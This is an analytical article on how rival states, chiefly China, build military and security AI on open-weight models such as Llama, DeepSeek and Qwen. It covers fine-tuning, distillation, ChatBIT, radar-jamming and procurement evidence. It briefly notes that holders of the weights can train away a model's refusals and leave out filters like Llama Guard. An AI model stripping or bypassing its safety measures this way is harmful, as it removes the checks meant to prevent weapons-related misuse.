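# Open-weight models as foundations for rival states' military and frontier AI programs

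## What is an open-weight model, and how can a state build on one?

An open-weight model is an artificial intelligence (AI) model that anyone can download, change and run on their own computers, because its developer has published its weights, the parameters learned in training. The developer of a closed model keeps the weights and lets outsiders use the model only through a service, such as a chat website. Llama, from the American company Meta, and R1, from the Chinese company DeepSeek, are open-weight models. Anthropic's Claude and OpenAI's GPT-5 are closed, although OpenAI also published two open-weight models, gpt-oss-120b and gpt-oss-20b, in August 2025. Chinese military researchers built the chatbot ChatBIT from Llama in 2024. According to *US Leadership on Open-Weight Models is Key to Global AI Safety* (Hedlin, 2026), most of the capable open-weight models were Chinese by September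 2026.

Open-weight models are usually not "open source", though news reports often call them that. Open-source software comes with a permissive licence, and a fully open model would also come with its training data and training code. Meta released Llama under a restrictive licence and supplied the code for running it, but not its training data or training code (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026, *International AI Safety Report*). Someone who downloads Llama can use and alter it but cannot repeat the training that produced it.

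### Training, adapting and shrinking a model

A language model is a network of simple calculating units in many layers. The strength of each connection between two units is a number, and these numbers are the model's weights. There are about 20 billion of them in gpt-oss-20b and 2.8 trillion in Kimi K3, which the Chinese company Moonshot AI announced in July 2026.

Pretraining sets the weights' values. The model predicts each next word in trillions of words of text, and an algorithm adjusts the weights slightly after every wrong prediction. A model that has processed enough text about navies will complete "the frigate returned to" with "port", and the same weights also come to encode grammar, chemistry and programming. This stage takes weeks or months on tens or hundreds of thousands of specialised chips. Bengio and colleagues estimate that developing a leading system from scratch costs hundreds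 of millions of dollars. A builder who starts from an already trained model, called the base, avoids the cost of pretraining it.

Fine-tuning is further training of an existing model on a much smaller set of examples. EdgeRunner AI, an American company that sells AI software to the military, fine-tuned gpt-oss-20b on 1.6 million question-and-answer records. *EdgeRunner 20B* (FitzGerald, Lazaridis and colleagues, 2025) describes how the records were made. One language model summarised each military document, another wrote questions and answers from it, and a third graded the pairs, repairing some and discarding others. The company compared its model with GPT-5 on four military test sets, each at three levels of reasoning effort. Its model won three of the twelve comparisons, lost two and tied seven. The ties are weak evidence that the models perform equally well, because three of the test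 sets have fewer than 450 questions and the margins of error are wide. The company also wrote the tests and keeps them secret. Even so, a team of twenty authors made a specialised military assistant from a model they could download for free, without pretraining one themselves.

Full fine-tuning adjusts every weight, which demands a lot of memory when the model is large. Low-rank adaptation (LoRA) avoids most of the expense. The builder leaves an original weight matrix W₀ fixed and trains two thin matrices, B and A, whose product has the same shape as W₀. The adapted model then uses

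W = W₀ + BA.

If W₀ has 4,096 rows and 4,096 columns, it holds about 16.8 million weights. If B has only 8 columns and A only 8 rows, together they hold 65,536 numbers, or about 0.4% as many. B starts at zero, so the model behaves exactly like the original when training begins. At the end the builder adds BA to W₀, and the adapted model needs no more computation to run than the original, as *BaLoRA* (2026) explains. *LoRA* (2021), which introduced the method, reports that it cut the number of trainable parameters for GPT-3, a 175-billion-parameter model, by a factor of 10,000 and the memory requirement by a factor of three. *Towards Adapting Open-Source Large Language Models for Expert-Level Clinical Note Generation* (2024) describes a civilian example, in which researchers taught a 13-billion-parameter Llama 2 to write doctors' notes by training under 1% of its weights.

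Quantization means storing each weight with fewer bits, which makes it less precise. Twenty billion weights fill about 40 gigabytes at 16 bits each, but only about 10 at 4 bits, which a good laptop can hold. OpenAI released the largest layers of gpt-oss-20b in a 4-bit format. FitzGerald and colleagues expanded them to 16 bits for training and then shrank them again. They measured the original gpt-oss-20b at 23 tokens (word fragments) a second on a MacBook Air and 262 on a single high-end graphics card, compared with 155 for GPT-5 through OpenAI's service. The largest models are still too big for such machines. Kimi K3 would fill 1.4 terabytes even at 4 bits.

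In distillation, one model (the student) trains on the outputs of another (the teacher). FitzGerald and colleagues also tried this. They had the larger gpt-oss-120b write out reasoning for every training record and trained the smaller model on it. Every run with the added reasoning did worse than the matching run without it. They suggest this may be because they wanted to add military facts, not improve reasoning. In September 2024, an institute of the Academy of Military Science, a research body of China's armed forces, the People's Liberation Army (PLA), applied for a patent on a distillation method for summarising intelligence cheaply. The application names closed models such as GPT-4 and Claude alongside open ones such as Llama, according to *Artificial Eyes* (Haver, 2025), a study for the security company Recorded Future.

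### Why a military wants weights it can hold

An army cannot count on reaching a data centre in wartime, because an enemy may destroy the building or cut the connection. Even in peacetime, secrecy rules keep classified work off public networks. FitzGerald and colleagues give these as the main reasons for running models on local machines. Many classified networks are "air-gapped", meaning they have no connection to the internet. *The End of the Foundation Model Era* (2026) observes that an agency can run and fine-tune gpt-oss on such a network without having a relationship with OpenAI or negotiating a usage policy.

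A military can also use a closed model on classified networks, but only under a contract. Fortune (2026) reported that Claude reached the Pentagon's classified networks through a 2024 deal with Palantir and Amazon Web Services, which ran the secure software and cloud services around it. The PLA could not expect such a deal from an American developer, though it could seek one from a Chinese developer. Open weights are therefore most useful to a military whose own country has no adequate model, and they have presumably become less useful to the PLA as Chinese models have improved.

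Open weights are especially useful when the training data is secret, because a state can fine-tune the model on its own computers. In October 2024, the Ordnance Science and Research Academy of China, part of the state arms maker NORINCO, applied for a patent on a military model. The model was made by fine-tuning ChatGLM, an open-weight family from the Chinese company Zhipu AI and Tsinghua University, on reports from human sources, intercepted signals and satellite imagery. No intelligence service would send such material to a foreign company's servers. But holding the weights solves only part of the problem. Researchers at the Academy of Military Science, whom Haver also cites, listed data leakage and the use of state secrets for training among their difficulties.

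A state that holds a model's weights can also adapt the model as its missions change. *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, a brief from the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS), a Washington think tank, argues that the Pentagon's models need retuning with government data as operating conditions shift, and that any qualified contractor can do this work if the weights are open. A commercial model may refuse questions about weapons or attacks, but a builder with the weights can train it to stop refusing.

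A state that relies on a closed model can also lose access to it. In June 2026 the US Department of Commerce ordered Anthropic to obtain licences before providing its two most advanced models to any foreign person. The company could not quickly tell foreign users from American ones, so it disabled both models for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) recounts how government users in allied countries lost access without warning, and recommends open-weight models as a hedge against a repeat.

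No government order could do the same to weights that people have already downloaded. Hosting sites can delete their copies, which deters casual users, but anyone who kept a copy can run it or post it elsewhere. A developer can release a closed model's weights at any time but can never undo the release, and *Frontier Open-Weight AI Risk Management Framework* (Tse, Galeev and colleagues, 2026) treats this asymmetry as a defining feature of open release. *Toward a Threat Actor Profiling Taxonomy for Pre-Release Risk Management* (Zhang, 2026) notes that after publishing a model, a company can no longer update the safety filters, revoke access, monitor use or shut the system down.

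A downloaded model doesn't include its developer's later improvements, so a state that relies on other people's releases still needs the next one. It also needs hardware for large models. In *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, Khawam (2026) accepts that developers lose control of a model once they publish it, but argues that export controls can still work at the right chokepoints.

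### Four ways to build on a release

A headline that a military system "uses Llama" can describe several things, which differ in what the builder receives and therefore in what the builder would have lacked if Meta had not released the weights.

| Route | What the builder receives | What the builder must supply | Effect of withholding the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Running the model as it is | All its abilities as of the release | Computers to run it | Builder needs another finished model |
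| Fine-tuning it | The same abilities, as a base to adapt | Examples, engineers, modest training hardware | Builder needs another base |
| Using it as the student in distillation | General abilities from the student, new skills from the teacher | Access to a teacher; training hardware | Builder needs another student; the teacher may stay within reach |
| Copying its design and training new weights | The layout of the network and any published methods | The whole of pretraining: data, chips, money | Little, if the papers still appear |

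Distillation causes the most confusion because it involves two models, a teacher and a student trained on the teacher's outputs, and only one of them needs to be open. A joint report from the House Homeland Security Committee (November 2026) concluded that much of China's apparent AI progress rests on capabilities extracted from American models. Where the teacher was closed, withholding open weights would not have prevented that extraction and could only have denied the builder an open model to use as the student.

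A laboratory that copies only a model's design avoids the experiments needed to find a good layout, but it still has to pay for all of the pretraining. It can reproduce Llama's layout exactly, down to the number of layers, and still train every weight itself. Nearly all leading language models use the transformer, a network layout that researchers published openly, so a similar design is weak evidence that one model came from another.

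Companies blur these distinctions in their publicity. DataExa, a Chinese defence contractor, announced in October 2023 that the platform behind its military model integrated ChatGLM, Llama and BLOOM, an open-weight model from the international research project BigScience. A month later, a DataExa video showed ChatGLM running the intelligence chatbot. Haver, who collected both items, did not check such firms' technical claims and warns that sellers have reason to exaggerate. Neither item shows what Llama contributed to the product, if anything.

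### Use and speed-up

The dispute over open releases is about how much they sped up these programs. Advocates of restriction want the weights of capable general models withheld, by law or by agreement, and argue that each open release gives rivals capabilities they would otherwise lack. Critics answer that rivals could have used their own models, other countries' releases, or the outputs of closed models instead. Marks (2026), a retired American major general, similarly argues that other countries will keep releasing open models whatever the United States does. Both sides can accept every documented case of a Chinese military laboratory using Llama and still disagree about what that laboratory would have done without it.

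Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, offers a model that makes the difference precise. Count time from the release date. Let T be the moment at which a builder would have had an adequate substitute if the developer had withheld the weights, and let ℓ be the time the builder needs to put the released weights to work. With the release, the builder has a working model at T or ℓ, whichever comes first. The time saved is therefore

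T − min(T, ℓ),

which is T − ℓ if the released weights come into use first and zero if the substitute does. Evidence of use can establish ℓ. It leaves T open, and T carries the whole argument.

T depends on all the builder's other routes to a substitute, including its own development, theft, distillation and a competitor's release. Commey gives each route a constant rate of success, and the average wait is one divided by the sum of those rates. A laboratory whose only alternative is to develop a model itself, at a rate of 0.5 a year, would wait two years on average. Adding a second route, such as a domestic open release, at a rate of 1.5 a year would cut the average wait to six months. An outside observer would see the laboratory download the same American model in both cases. The benefit also shrinks with time. Commey assumes, rather than measures, a baseline rate of 0.95 a year for sophisticated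 adversaries. At that rate, an adversary has a 39% chance of still lacking a substitute after one year and a 6% chance after three.

A December 2024 patent application from the Academy of Military Science proposed fine-tuning a general model to write Chinese news briefs from English-language websites. It listed Llama, BLOOM and three Chinese models as possible bases: ChatGLM, Alibaba's Qwen and a model from Baichuan. If any of these would have been adequate, Llama saved the applicants no time by that date. But the list is not evidence that the Chinese models worked equally well, or that there were adequate alternatives in early 2023, when there were fewer models to choose from. Adequacy also depends on the task, because a model that is good enough to summarise news may be useless for planning a cyberattack.

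The substitutes argument also has a weakness, because Commey assumes that the routes are independent. If Chinese developers built their own models partly on American releases, then withholding those releases would have delayed the substitutes too, and T would be longer than a catalogue of Chinese models suggests. Bengio and colleagues raise a related objection to judging each release by its marginal risk, the risk it adds to what already exists. Each release can look harmless compared with the one before it, even if together they add a lot of risk.

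A laboratory may save months by studying an open model's design and then training its own weights. This would leave no trace of use, so observers could underestimate how much the open model helped.

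## What did Chinese military researchers build on Llama?

The best-known example is ChatBIT, a chatbot for military questions that six Chinese researchers made by fine-tuning a Llama model with 13 billion parameters. They described it in June 2024 in *Large language model-driven open-source intelligence cognition* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2024), published in a journal of the PLA's National University of Defense Technology. ChatBIT became international news on 1 November 2024, when Reuters published *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta's Llama* (Pomfret and Pang, 2024). The same day, the Jamestown Foundation, a Washington think tank, published *PRC Adapts Meta's Llama for Military and Security AI Applications* (Cheung, 2024), a survey of this and other Chinese security research on Llama.

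Cheung told Reuters that this was the first substantial evidence of PLA experts systematically trying to put open models to military use. The evidence is a handful of research papers describing experiments and plans. Neither Reuters nor Cheung identified a military unit using a Llama-based system.

### Who made ChatBIT, and how

Two of the six authors worked for the Academy of Military Science, Geng Guotong at its Military Science Information Research Center and Li Weiwei at its National Innovation Institute of Defense Technology. Three others, including the lead author Zhang Huaping, worked at the Beijing Institute of Technology (BIT), which ChatBIT is probably named after. The sixth was at Minzu University of China. Haver classes both universities as civilian, and the article lists a grant from Beijing's municipal science foundation. This record shows a university-led project with two military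 co-authors, which is not enough to call ChatBIT "the PLA's chatbot."

The researchers wanted a model for open-source intelligence, which is intelligence drawn from public material such as news reports and websites. They considered existing language models unfit for direct use in this work because the models hallucinate, or produce false statements in fluent prose. So they collected about 100,000 military dialogue records from the internet, fine-tuned Llama on them, and compared the result with Vicuna-13B, another chatbot made from Llama. Cheung cites their article in his account of LoRA, so they probably used that method.

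Fine-tuning on this scale is cheap. LMSYS's *Vicuna* (2023) reports that a team from several universities fine-tuned the 13-billion-parameter LLaMA on about 70,000 conversations in one day, using eight high-end chips, for about $300. Meta had used 135,000 chip-hours to pretrain that model. ChatBIT was made with the same kind of fine-tuning, on a base model of the same size and a somewhat larger dataset.

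### Which Llama was it?

Pomfret and Pang name the base as Llama 2 13B and date its release to February 2023, but Meta released the first LLaMA that month and Llama 2 in July. *Aiwu Large Model+* (Cui, Gao and colleagues, 2024), a paper from the engineering university of the People's Armed Police, China's paramilitary force, gives both release dates. Cheung also links the base to Llama 2, but gives it an early 2023 release and a training corpus of one trillion tokens. Both of those details match the first LLaMA, since Meta trained Llama 2 on two trillion.

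The base model was almost certainly the first LLaMA. Zhang and colleagues call it "LLaMA-13B", without a 2, and Haver follows them with "Llama 13B". Their choice of Vicuna as the opponent is weaker evidence, because LMSYS built the original Vicuna on the first LLaMA but released a version based on Llama 2 in August 2023. Later commentary has kept the Reuters version. *ChatBIT and the Militarisation of Open-Source AI* (Acen, 2025), for example, names Llama-2-13b.

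The correction makes the base model 16 months old when the ChatBIT article appeared, instead of 11. It also complicates the case as an example of open release, because the most cited military use of an "open" American model probably began with weights that Meta had tried to restrict to approved researchers. Meta released Llama 2 publicly, but it gave the first LLaMA's weights only to researchers who applied, and someone leaked them online within about a week. Zhang and colleagues could have obtained LLaMA by applying or by downloading a leaked copy.

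### What the test scores measure

Zhang and colleagues compared ChatBIT with Vicuna on four automatic scores. Each measures how much the wording of a model's answer overlaps with that of an answer the testers treat as correct.

BLEU, which researchers devised for machine translation, starts from the model's answer. For each length n from one to four words, the tester finds pₙ, the share of n-word sequences in the answer that also occur in the reference. The score is

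BLEU = BP × (p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄)^(1/4),

where BP, the brevity penalty, equals 1 for answers longer than the reference and e^(1 − r/c) otherwise, with r the length of the reference and c that of the answer. Without the penalty, a model could score well by giving only a few safe words.

ROUGE, a family of scores for summaries, starts from the reference instead. ROUGE-1 is the share of the reference's words that the model's answer contains, and ROUGE-2 is the same share for two-word sequences. ROUGE-L uses the longest series of words that appears in the same order in both texts, even with other words in between. (Many testers also average in the overlap measured from the answer's side.)

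These scores can mislead. Suppose the reference answer is "The frigate left port on Monday". One model copies the phrasing but gets the day wrong, and another gives the right day in different words. They score as follows on a scale of 0 to 100.

| Score | "The frigate left port on Sunday" (wrong) | "On Monday the warship sailed" (right) |
|---|---|---|
| BLEU | 76 | 0 |
| ROUGE-1 | 83 | 50 |
| ROUGE-2 | 80 | 20 |
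| ROUGE-L | 83 | 33 |

The wrong answer scores higher on every metric. Over a large test set such accidents partly cancel out, and a model that knows the subject will usually share more vocabulary with the reference than one that doesn't. But the scores hardly change when an answer confuses Sunday with Monday, an error that matters a great deal to an intelligence analyst. This is especially a problem for a project whose stated purpose was to reduce hallucination, because a fluent but false answer can share most of its words with the correct one.

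ChatBIT beat Vicuna by 2.39 points on BLEU, 3.21 on ROUGE-1, 2.26 on ROUGE-2 and 1.59 on ROUGE-L. The article's abstract gives these margins without the scores, and a two-point lead is a larger relative improvement over a score of 5 than over a score of 40. Vicuna was also a weak baseline for this comparison, because LMSYS had trained it on conversations that people had with ChatGPT and shared online, whereas ChatBIT had trained on military questions and answers. Models pick up the phrasing of their training examples, so ChatBIT would probably have gained on these word-overlap scores even if it had learned few new facts. The abstract mentions no Chinese model in the comparison, so the result doesn't indicate whether Llama was a better base than a model from Zhipu or Alibaba.

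Cheung describes how ChatBIT and Vicuna answered two sample questions from the article. Asked about the US Army Research Laboratory, ChatBIT accurately described the lab's work on AI, cybersecurity and drones, while Vicuna answered incorrectly. Asked about two measures that Chinese planners use to evaluate weapons systems, ChatBIT explained them in depth and Vicuna only superficially. These examples are better evidence of usefulness than the scores, but there are only two, and the authors chose them. Both questions also cover background that an analyst could look up, and neither requires the model to weigh conflicting reports or notice that a source is lying, which is much of what intelligence analysts do.

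### Where the "90% of GPT-4" figure comes from

Pomfret and Pang write that ChatBIT outperformed models that were "roughly 90% as capable" as GPT-4. The 90% figure comes from LMSYS's announcement of Vicuna in March 2023, more than a year before the ChatBIT article, but people have mistakenly repeated it as a score for ChatBIT.

LMSYS put 80 general questions to several chatbots, including estimation puzzles, role play and coding tasks, and had GPT-4 grade each answer out of 10. Vicuna scored 638 points in total and the ChatGPT of the time scored 693, which is the source of the claim of more than 90%. LMSYS called the evaluation "fun and non-scientific" and warned that GPT-4 was not very good at judging coding and mathematics. Cheung mistakenly described the result as a comparison with GPT-4's own performance, and Reuters made the same error.

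ChatBIT's lead over Vicuna cannot be combined with this figure, because the figure comes from a model judging answers to general questions, while ChatBIT's lead was measured by word overlap on military questions. No source gives a measured comparison between ChatBIT and GPT-4.

Cheung reports that the researchers considered ChatBIT ready for military question-answering, situational analysis and operational support. Pomfret and Pang found no statement that anyone had put it into service. The researchers wrote that strategic planning, simulation training and command decision-making "will be explored" after further refinement. Reuters could not confirm the model's capabilities, and China's Defence Ministry, the researchers and their institutions did not reply to its questions.

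### Radar jamming, simulated forces and policing

In an October 2024 paper, researchers at the Aviation Industry Corporation of China (AVIC), a state aircraft maker, reported using Llama 2 to help train a program that jams enemy radar to protect an aircraft in air combat. The program was a reinforcement-learning agent, which tries actions in a simulator, receives a numerical reward for each result, and gradually shifts towards actions with higher rewards. According to Cheung, Llama 2 chose the parameters for disrupting the radar, while the agent made quick adjustments as the opponent manoeuvred. Cheung also cites the paper for direct preference optimisation, a fine-tuning method that uses pairs of good and bad answers to train a model to favour the good ones.

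With Llama's guidance, the agent's reward rose by about 25–31% in simulation, which Cheung attributes to more successful jamming and fewer wasted actions. But the percentage can't be read as a military gain, because the designers of a simulation decide how many points each outcome is worth. A rise from 40 to 50 points, for example, is a gain of 25%. If the designers had given every run 60 extra points, the same improvement would have been from 100 to 110, or 10%, with no change in the agent's behaviour. The experiment also depended on how faithfully the simulator imitated a real radar and its operators. It does suggest that a general language model can help train a narrow one, which is a less obvious use of Llama than a chatbot. The reported gain doesn't show whether the job needed Llama in particular.

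A research institute of NORINCO, the arms maker, explored using Llama 2 for computer-generated forces, the simulated units that troops face or command in a training exercise. Conventional simulated units tend to follow fixed scripts, which soldiers can beat once they have seen them. The NORINCO researchers wanted a language model to process the simulated terrain, threats and enemy movements, choose actions that fit the mission, and write varied behaviour for individual units. Their August 2024 conference paper includes a diagram of a loop for training Llama 2-70B, the largest model in that generation. Cheung cites their work in describing reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which people compare a model's outputs and further training makes the kind they prefer more likely. He reports no test results from this project and describes its benefit to PLA training as potential.

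Proposals for "smart policing" concern domestic security, though news reports often list them with the military cases. In articles from June and August 2024, security researchers proposed using Llama-based models to extract facts from police reports, write incident summaries and classify events, so that officers could spend more time on emergencies. The models could also process social media posts, surveillance transcripts and crime records. A heading in Cheung's study describes Llama-based models as "deployed" for predictive policing and electronic warfare, but in the text he says only that researchers were studying the techniques, for instance in Yueqing, a city in Zhejiang province.

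| Project | Base | What the researchers reported | Stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| ChatBIT (two universities and two Academy of Military Science institutes) | LLaMA-13B | Higher word-overlap scores than Vicuna-13B | Experiment |
| Radar jamming (AVIC) | Llama 2 | 25–31% higher reward | Experiment in simulation |
| Computer-generated forces (NORINCO institute) | Llama 2-70B | A design for training and using the model | Proposal |
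| Smart policing (security researchers) | Llama | Intended uses, with study under way in Yueqing | Proposal |

The papers show that military and defence-industry researchers were able to experiment with Llama and thought it worth their time. They don't establish Cheung's broader conclusion that China's adaptations of Llama are improving its defence capabilities. Militaries don't publish everything they use, so the lack of a known deployment is only weak evidence that there was none. But academics need articles and defence firms need customers, and a fashionable foreign model was an easy subject for both in 2024, so they had reasons to publish about Llama even if the military wasn't using it.

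### What Llama lacked

Chinese researchers found two main faults in Llama, according to Cheung. It was trained on little Chinese text, so it missed nuances of the language and its cultural context, and its general-purpose training data contained too little about military strategy and security work.

The first fault was severe in the original LLaMA. According to Cui and colleagues, filtered English web pages made up 67% of its training data, and another cleaned set of English web pages made up 15%. Code, books, scientific papers and a question-and-answer site supplied most of the rest. The only deliberately multilingual part was Wikipedia, at 4.5%, and it covered 20 languages written in the Latin or Cyrillic alphabets, which excluded Chinese. A team that wanted a Chinese-speaking military assistant therefore had to teach the model much of the language as well as the subject.

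Fine-tuning could supply some of the missing military knowledge, but only what the training records contained. Zhang and colleagues collected their records from the internet, so ChatBIT could learn how people discuss military matters in public but little that was secret. Cui and colleagues argue that general models lack a real grasp of command language partly because secrecy rules keep the relevant documents out of public training data.

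Cui and colleagues studied Llama's faults because they were choosing a base for their own system, Aiwu. Aiwu is a "virtual staff officer" that takes spoken orders from a commander, queries databases and smaller specialised models, and drafts a plan. To imitate a closed military network, the team installed Meta's LLaMA-7B and two small Chinese models from the ChatGLM family, GLM-6B and GLM3-6B, on a machine with two graphics cards. They also tried larger Chinese models over the internet, including Baidu's Ernie 3.5 and Zhipu's GLM-4.

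All the models were usable for picking out military entities, such as units and places, from a text. All could draft plans good enough to consult, but the team marked LLaMA down for its weaker Chinese. Direct military questions sometimes triggered the larger online models' content filters, and models of that size were hard to run on a closed network. The team chose GLM-6B and later moved to GLM3-6B. They tested Aiwu on an imaginary earthquake, for which it had to find nearby rescue forces, work out a route and write a march plan.

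Llama's foreign origin also counted against it. Cui and colleagues class it as outside China's control and describe the GLM models as domestic. With Llama, they would have depended on an American company for later versions and had to trust training data they had not chosen.

This paper appeared in May 2024, a month before the ChatBIT article. So at least one team in China's armed forces had already compared Llama with a Chinese substitute of similar size and preferred the substitute. The comparison was rough. It used grades such as "usable" instead of measuring accuracy, and it didn't include the 13-billion-parameter model that Zhang and colleagues used. A larger Llama may well have been better at some tasks. The team also found that GLM-6B had weak memory and language skills and that leading questions could easily mislead it.

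Later in 2024, another defence group did work much closer to ChatBIT's, but without using Llama. Zhao, Wang and colleagues (2024) fine-tuned a GLM model to find names, relationships and events in public texts, and reported good results on all three tasks in *Large language models for open-source intelligence information extraction*. Most of the team worked at an institute of the China Aerospace Science and Industry Corporation, a state missile maker. NORINCO also had projects with and without Llama. One of its institutes designed simulated forces around Llama 2, and another sought a patent on the ChatGLM-based intelligence model in the same year.

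Cheung calls Llama "a preferred model" for Chinese military and security applications. He cites the Aiwu paper among his evidence of Llama's limitations but doesn't mention that its authors rejected Llama. By mid-2024, then, ChatBIT's makers probably had a workable Chinese base model available, so Llama would have saved them little time. This inference is weaker for early 2023, when Chinese teams were just starting to experiment and had fewer base models to choose from. PLA interest moved further towards domestic models in 2025, after DeepSeek released R1.

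### Meta's reply and its licence

Molly Montgomery, Meta's director of public policy, told Reuters that any PLA use of the company's models was "unauthorized and contrary to our acceptable use policy". Dawn's *Chinese researchers develop AI model for military use on back of Meta’s Llama* (2024), a fuller copy of the Reuters report, also includes a statement from a Meta spokesperson, who said any Chinese use of "a single, and outdated, version" of Llama was irrelevant because China was already investing more than a trillion dollars to overtake the United States in AI.

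Meta was fair to call the model "outdated". It had released Llama 3.1 in July 2024 and Llama 3.2 in September, so the first LLaMA was several versions old by the time of the Reuters report. "Single" was less accurate, because the same report described AVIC's work with Llama 2, and Cheung added NORINCO's. The investment figure doesn't answer the concern either, because a free base model can save a particular laboratory some months even in a country that spends a trillion dollars on AI. To show that Llama was irrelevant, Meta would have needed to show that the researchers had an equally good alternative, and the Aiwu paper is better evidence for that than China's total budget.

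Joelle Pineau, then a vice president of AI research at Meta, called ChatBIT's 100,000 training records "a drop in the ocean" compared with the trillions of tokens used to train most such models, and questioned what the researchers had achieved. But those trillions of tokens are used in pretraining, which Meta had already done. ChatBIT's records were used for fine-tuning, where 100,000 is an ordinary number. LMSYS used fewer to make Vicuna. A small dataset is what one would expect from researchers who could start with another developer's model. Pineau had better grounds for doubting the result, since the published scores don't show that ChatBIT gained a militarily important ability.

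Meta's terms forbade using its models for "military, warfare, nuclear industries or applications, espionage". They also banned weapons development, content meant to incite violence, and other activities subject to American defence export controls. A service with more than 700 million users needed a separate licence from Meta. Cheung notes that Meta had permitted only research and non-commercial use of the first LLaMA.

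Meta had few ways to enforce any of this because it could not monitor or revoke downloaded copies. It could sue a company that broke the licence and had assets in the United States, but a lawsuit against a PLA institute would be unlikely to stop anyone in China from running the model. Reuters and Cheung learned of ChatBIT from an article that its developers had published, and a team that kept its work quiet would probably have escaped notice.

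Cheung describes such licence terms as "paper tigers" and argues for stronger oversight of open models. William Hannas, an analyst at Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology, doubted that anyone could keep China "out of the cookie jar", because its best scientists collaborate too closely with American ones. Hannas was talking about knowledge, which spreads through papers and colleagues. A developer can still withhold a model's weights when the ideas behind it are public. But neither view gives much reason to expect results from a stricter licence, which would rely on the user's consent and couldn't restrain a foreign military that had decided to ignore it.

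The ban kept those who respected it, including American defence contractors, from doing openly what Chinese researchers had done without permission. In November 2024, within days of the Reuters report, Meta changed its policy to let US government agencies and defence contractors use Llama for cybersecurity and intelligence work. Acen sees the change as a sign of how hard it is to hold companies to their stated principles on military AI.

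Acen also recommends technical safeguards such as Llama Guard, a Meta model that detects potentially harmful outputs. Llama Guard can help a company that wants to keep its service within the rules. But it is separate from the main model, so a military laboratory with the weights on its own computers can leave it out.

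## What has the Chinese military sought since 2025?

DeepSeek released its V3 model in December 2024 and R1, which writes out intermediate steps before it answers, a month later. By February 2025, PLA units and Chinese defence companies were naming DeepSeek in procurement notices, which are published requests for bids. In later notices they also named Alibaba's Qwen, Moonshot AI's Kimi and models from MiniMax. The work ranges from translating documents to directing groups of unmanned vehicles.

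A procurement notice is stronger evidence of demand than a research paper like the one on ChatBIT, because the unit that issues it expects to spend money. But the notice is only a request, so it doesn't show what the unit received or whether the product worked.

### From Llama to DeepSeek

For her June 2025 study, Haver searched procurement records, patents, research papers and military newspapers. The procurement records contained hundreds of likely references to generative AI, most from late 2023 onwards. By late May 2025, they included over 150 references to DeepSeek, a figure that counts some documents more than once. DeepSeek appeared much more often than ChatGLM or Qwen, although both had been available for longer.

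Patent applications from 2024 are more mixed. An October application from the National University of Defense Technology (NUDT), on processing satellite imagery with language models, refers repeatedly to Meta's Llama 2 7B and Code Llama 7B. In June, an institute of the Academy of Military Science proposed using GPT-3.5 Turbo, a closed OpenAI model, to help build datasets of political and economic events. But DataExa, the contractor that had listed Llama among its platform's models in 2023, based a September 2024 application on Qwen.

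In an October 2025 report carried by the Taipei Times (2025) and The Jerusalem Post, Reuters found that PLA entities strongly preferred DeepSeek. Its reporters reviewed hundreds of papers, patents and procurement records. A dozen notices from PLA entities that year named DeepSeek, and only one named Qwen. The sample is small and Reuters did not explain how it searched, so the ratio is a poor measure of each model's share of military work.

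A larger survey, *DeepSeek Use in PRC Military and Public Security Systems* (Cheung and Lau, 2025), counted "dozens" of distinct documents over six months that called for tools based on DeepSeek. The Jamestown Foundation gave Reuters early access to the survey, but Reuters could not verify all of the documents. The PLA's procurement site posts about 25,000 notices a day, or some 4.5 million in six months, so even 90 DeepSeek notices would be only one in 50,000. Cheung and Lau acknowledge that the numbers are small but consider the focus on one company significant.

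DeepSeek's popularity is probably due partly to its quality and partly to politics. PLA authors praise the model for advancing "algorithmic sovereignty", meaning less dependence on Western technology, and credit it with running advanced reasoning on Huawei's chips. Hardware changed more slowly than the choice of model. In two years of patent filings by NUDT and a group of universities with defence ties, Reuters found 35 applications that cited Nvidia's A100 chip and 15 that cited Huawei's Ascend chips.

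The shift from Llama to DeepSeek also looks sharper than it was because the evidence for the two models comes from different kinds of documents. Llama appears mainly in papers and patents, whose authors can mention any model they have tried. DeepSeek appears largely in public notices, where a PLA unit would have had political reasons not to request an American model in any year. Neither Haver nor Cheung and Lau describe a notice that requests Llama by name.

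Haver did find one notice that mentions an American developer. In August 2024, a research institute of the state shipbuilder CSSC requested a document-processing tool that would work with "an OpenAI interface". She concludes that the institute was probably seeking OpenAI's technology, but the phrase may refer only to the interface's format, which many other developers, including DeepSeek, also use to let programs connect to their models.

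### What the notices request

Many of the examples come from the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) at Georgetown University. *The National Security Case for Limiting China's Access to Advanced U.S. Compute*, by McFaul and Bresnick, draws on thousands of AI-related PLA procurement documents from three years. The article supports tighter controls on chip exports, and CSET's Emerging Technology Observatory published it in April 2026, two days before a House committee was due to discuss such controls.

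Two House committees added more examples in November 2026. According to the House Select Committee on China's *Joint Investigation Report* (2026), their inquiry was mainly about American companies that use Chinese models, and the military purchases were a side issue. The IANS news report *China's military sought DeepSeek for cyber drills* (2026) describes these purchases in detail.

| Date of notice | What the buyer wanted | Models named | Source |
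|---|---|---|---|
| October 2024 | Models to run and adapt on a military office network | Zhipu's GLM | IANS |
| March 2025 | A cyber training range in Anhui province | DeepSeek "and other large models" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| May 2025 | Sixteen Nvidia H100 chips for research on electromagnetic and infrared modelling | "DeepSeek-70B", "Qwen-32B" | McFaul and Bresnick |
| August 2025 | One system for translation, extracting information, answering questions, drafting documents, analysing flight paths and comparing images | DeepSeek | McFaul and Bresnick |
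| January 2026 | Servers for an "intelligent command information system" | Qwen and DeepSeek | IANS |
| May, probably 2026 | Software and AI agents on a network with no internet access | DeepSeek, Qwen, Kimi, MiniMax | IANS |
| 2 July, probably 2026 | Help with writing and checking medical records, and with clinical decisions | DeepSeek or Qwen | IANS |
| 10 July, probably 2026 | A cyber training range | DeepSeek | IANS |

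IANS gives no year for the last three, but a news agency writing in November 2026 would normally mean 2026. McFaul and Bresnick also describe two requests without giving dates. One was for a DeepSeek-enabled system to command a "cluster" of unmanned vehicles, and the other was for a DeepSeek model to use with propaganda and "psychological attack" systems.

The October 2024 request for GLM came before DeepSeek released V3 and R1, so the military was already trying to procure Chinese models, as well as experimenting with them, when DeepSeek became famous.

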